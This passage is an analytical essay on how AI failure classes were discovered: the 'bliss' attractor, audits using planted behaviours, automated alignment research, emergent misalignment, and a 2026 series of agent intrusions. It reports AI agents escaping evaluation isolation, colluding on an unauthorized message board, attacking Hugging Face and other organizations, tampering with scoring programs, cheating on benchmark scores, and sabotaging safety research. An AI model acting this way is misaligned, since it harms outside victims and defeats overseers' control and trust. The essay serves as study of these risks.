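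In *Claude Finds God*, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish credit people with a larger part in the discovery. Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, had set up many open-ended conversations with as little steering as possible, and he noticed the bliss state when he read the transcripts. Bowman, his colleague, was trying to reproduce a different kind of strange conversation he had seen online, which was full of prophecies. He got almost no conversations of that kind, but the bliss state kept appearing.

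Neither experiment was designed to find this. Both researchers had already seen examples of the state on the internet but had assumed that someone had steered the models into it. People had therefore encountered the state before the experiments showed that it was the default outcome.

It is also debatable whether this is a failure, since two models exchanging emojis do little harm. Bowman favours the explanation that each copy slightly amplifies the other's warmth, and that this builds up over many messages. If that is right, this could be one instance of a broader class in which a small bias grows when a model responds to itself. One way to test for this class is to let copies of a model talk and check whether their conversations drift in the same direction.

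### Tests with planted failures

Researchers can measure an auditing agent's success if they plant the failure themselves. The red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours without knowing what they were, although people had to review its transcripts. Another Anthropic agent, which had to discover a model's hidden goal, succeeded in 13% of single runs. The success rate was 42% when many agents ran in parallel and the system combined their results.

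Four independent runs would be enough to reach 43% (1 − 0.87⁴) if the system always recognized the right answer, so the gain from running many agents was modest. Anthropic reports that the agents tend to fixate on their early hypotheses, similar to the anchoring Kettle saw. Agents based on the same model may well fixate on the same hypotheses.

Later tests work in much the same way. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours. In a separate Anthropic experiment, a person working with an auditing agent had to identify which of five models were saboteurs, and the pair classified all five correctly. Guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing this, but these saboteurs did not try to hide.

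These results show that an agent can find a failure nobody has described to it. They are weaker evidence that an agent can find new classes of failure, because a planted failure is always one that a person could think of.

### Automated repair of known failures

Machines may be better at fixing known failures than at finding new ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten widely studied failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, and a separate program scored the results.

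The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring one benchmark.

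The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures that people had addressed.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents in two ways. The human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and the scores had a typical random error of 2 points, the best one would look about 5 points better than it was.

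This study is evidence only about known failures, because people had named all ten and chosen the benchmarks before the agents started. Even then, training against a single benchmark did not produce a result that generalized. Monitoring also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and may have missed other cases.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving people wrongly confident that a model is safe. According to the paper, this is most likely in tasks that are hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that are easy to measure, so their success does not address that concern.

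### Emergent misalignment

People discovered emergent misalignment without an auditing agent. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with co-author Owain Evans, describes such models as "acting comically evil" in response to innocent questions.

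The team found this by accident while studying whether models can describe habits learned in training. As a control, they then trained a model on data in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

Researchers found variants within four months. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. OpenAI researchers reported the effect in other subject areas the same month. People chose the subjects, though language models wrote much of the new training data.

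In an interview with Evans, 80,000 Hours describes a later case in which Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more generally as a result. When Anthropic had the model help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

Emergent misalignment fits the claim well. Training a model on one narrow bad habit can affect more than that habit, contrary to what one might assume. This suggests asking the model about unrelated subjects after training. Petri could automate those questions, but it examines a model somebody has already trained, so a person would first have to choose the suspect training data.

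### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack from 11 to 13 July, during an evaluation of their hacking skills that was supposed to keep them isolated.

METR, which tests AI agents, examined the agents' conduct and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Reading all the messages and files at a minute each would take one person almost 1,200 hours, so the investigators probably used software to sort them.

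The victim reported the failure before the company running the evaluation had traced it. A test of hacking skill measures whether an agent completes its task, not whether it also attacks someone else. Dirty Pipe was discovered in a similar way, through a customer's complaint about damaged files.

### The searches that followed

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The earliest breach therefore happened about three months before the attack on Hugging Face. As with the C shell crash, a machine had produced an instance of the problem before people publicly described it.

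Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI's discovery, which suggests that the first case prompted the second search, although the dates alone are not proof. It is also unclear from the dates how much of the search was automated. Software is well suited to such a search, because once someone has decided that contact with outside systems counts as a failure, a program or language model can check stored logs for it.

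Meta and Google later reported more cases, and Reuters reported a fourth case from Anthropic in September. That month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. On 20 September, one of its agents contacted an outside chatbot during training, and OpenAI stopped the run.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. If each action occurred in a different run, a test of 20 runs would have a 97% chance of including at least one, so a fairly small test would have been enough to reveal the behaviour, provided that someone was counting such actions.

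AISI also measured how often different models showed a specific version of the failure that a victim had reported in July. The Next Web reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, running without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

### What earlier tests had shown

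Earlier tests had shown milder forms of the behaviour. In September 2024, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model described a security exercise in which the target had failed to start and the model used a fault in the test set-up to get the answer. In June 2025, METR reported that newer models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes tampered with the programs that scored their work.

Evaluators therefore knew that an agent might go outside its task to get a better score. If that is the failure class, the attack on Hugging Face is a variant in which the victim was a real company. Its scale and consequences were new, but the underlying false assumption was still that an agent will keep to its intended task.

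Auditing agents could not easily have given a more specific warning. Petri's auditor invents the results of the target's tool calls, so the target never touches a real network. Anthropic also notes that the auditor may be unable to simulate complex technical systems. Anthropic had assessed its models with Petri since 2025, but good results in those simulated conversations would have been weak evidence about how the models behave with real tools.

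Audits also become outdated as models improve. In summer 2025, Anthropic ran its auditing agent on OpenAI's then-current models in thousands of simulated interactions. Anthropic thought those models were unlikely to produce further major surprises, partly because people had already been using them for a while. The break-ins involved newer models, so they do not refute this judgment.

| Question | Spiritual bliss | Emergent misalignment | Intrusions of 2026 |
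|---|---|---|---|
| Who met the first instance? | People, who had posted examples online | People (Betley and colleagues) | People, in milder tests from 2024; Hugging Face reported the first public break-in |
| Who defined what counts as failure? | Nobody beforehand; people noticed a pattern | People, after the first odd answers | People, mostly after the first break-in |
| Who chose where to search? | People looking for surprising behaviour | People studying something else | Nobody for the first case; people for the later ones |
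| Who recognized that the instance was one of a class? | People, though the class is doubtful | People | People |

The strongest candidate for a new failure class in the July attack is the coordination between the agents. The evaluation relied on the assumption that agents running separately could not influence one another. Auditors can check this assumption by looking for any channel through which one agent's output can reach another. An audit that tests one model in one conversation at a time cannot reveal such a failure, however many conversations it runs. Researchers had discussed collusion between AI agents for years, though, so people had described even this danger before the agents produced an example of it.
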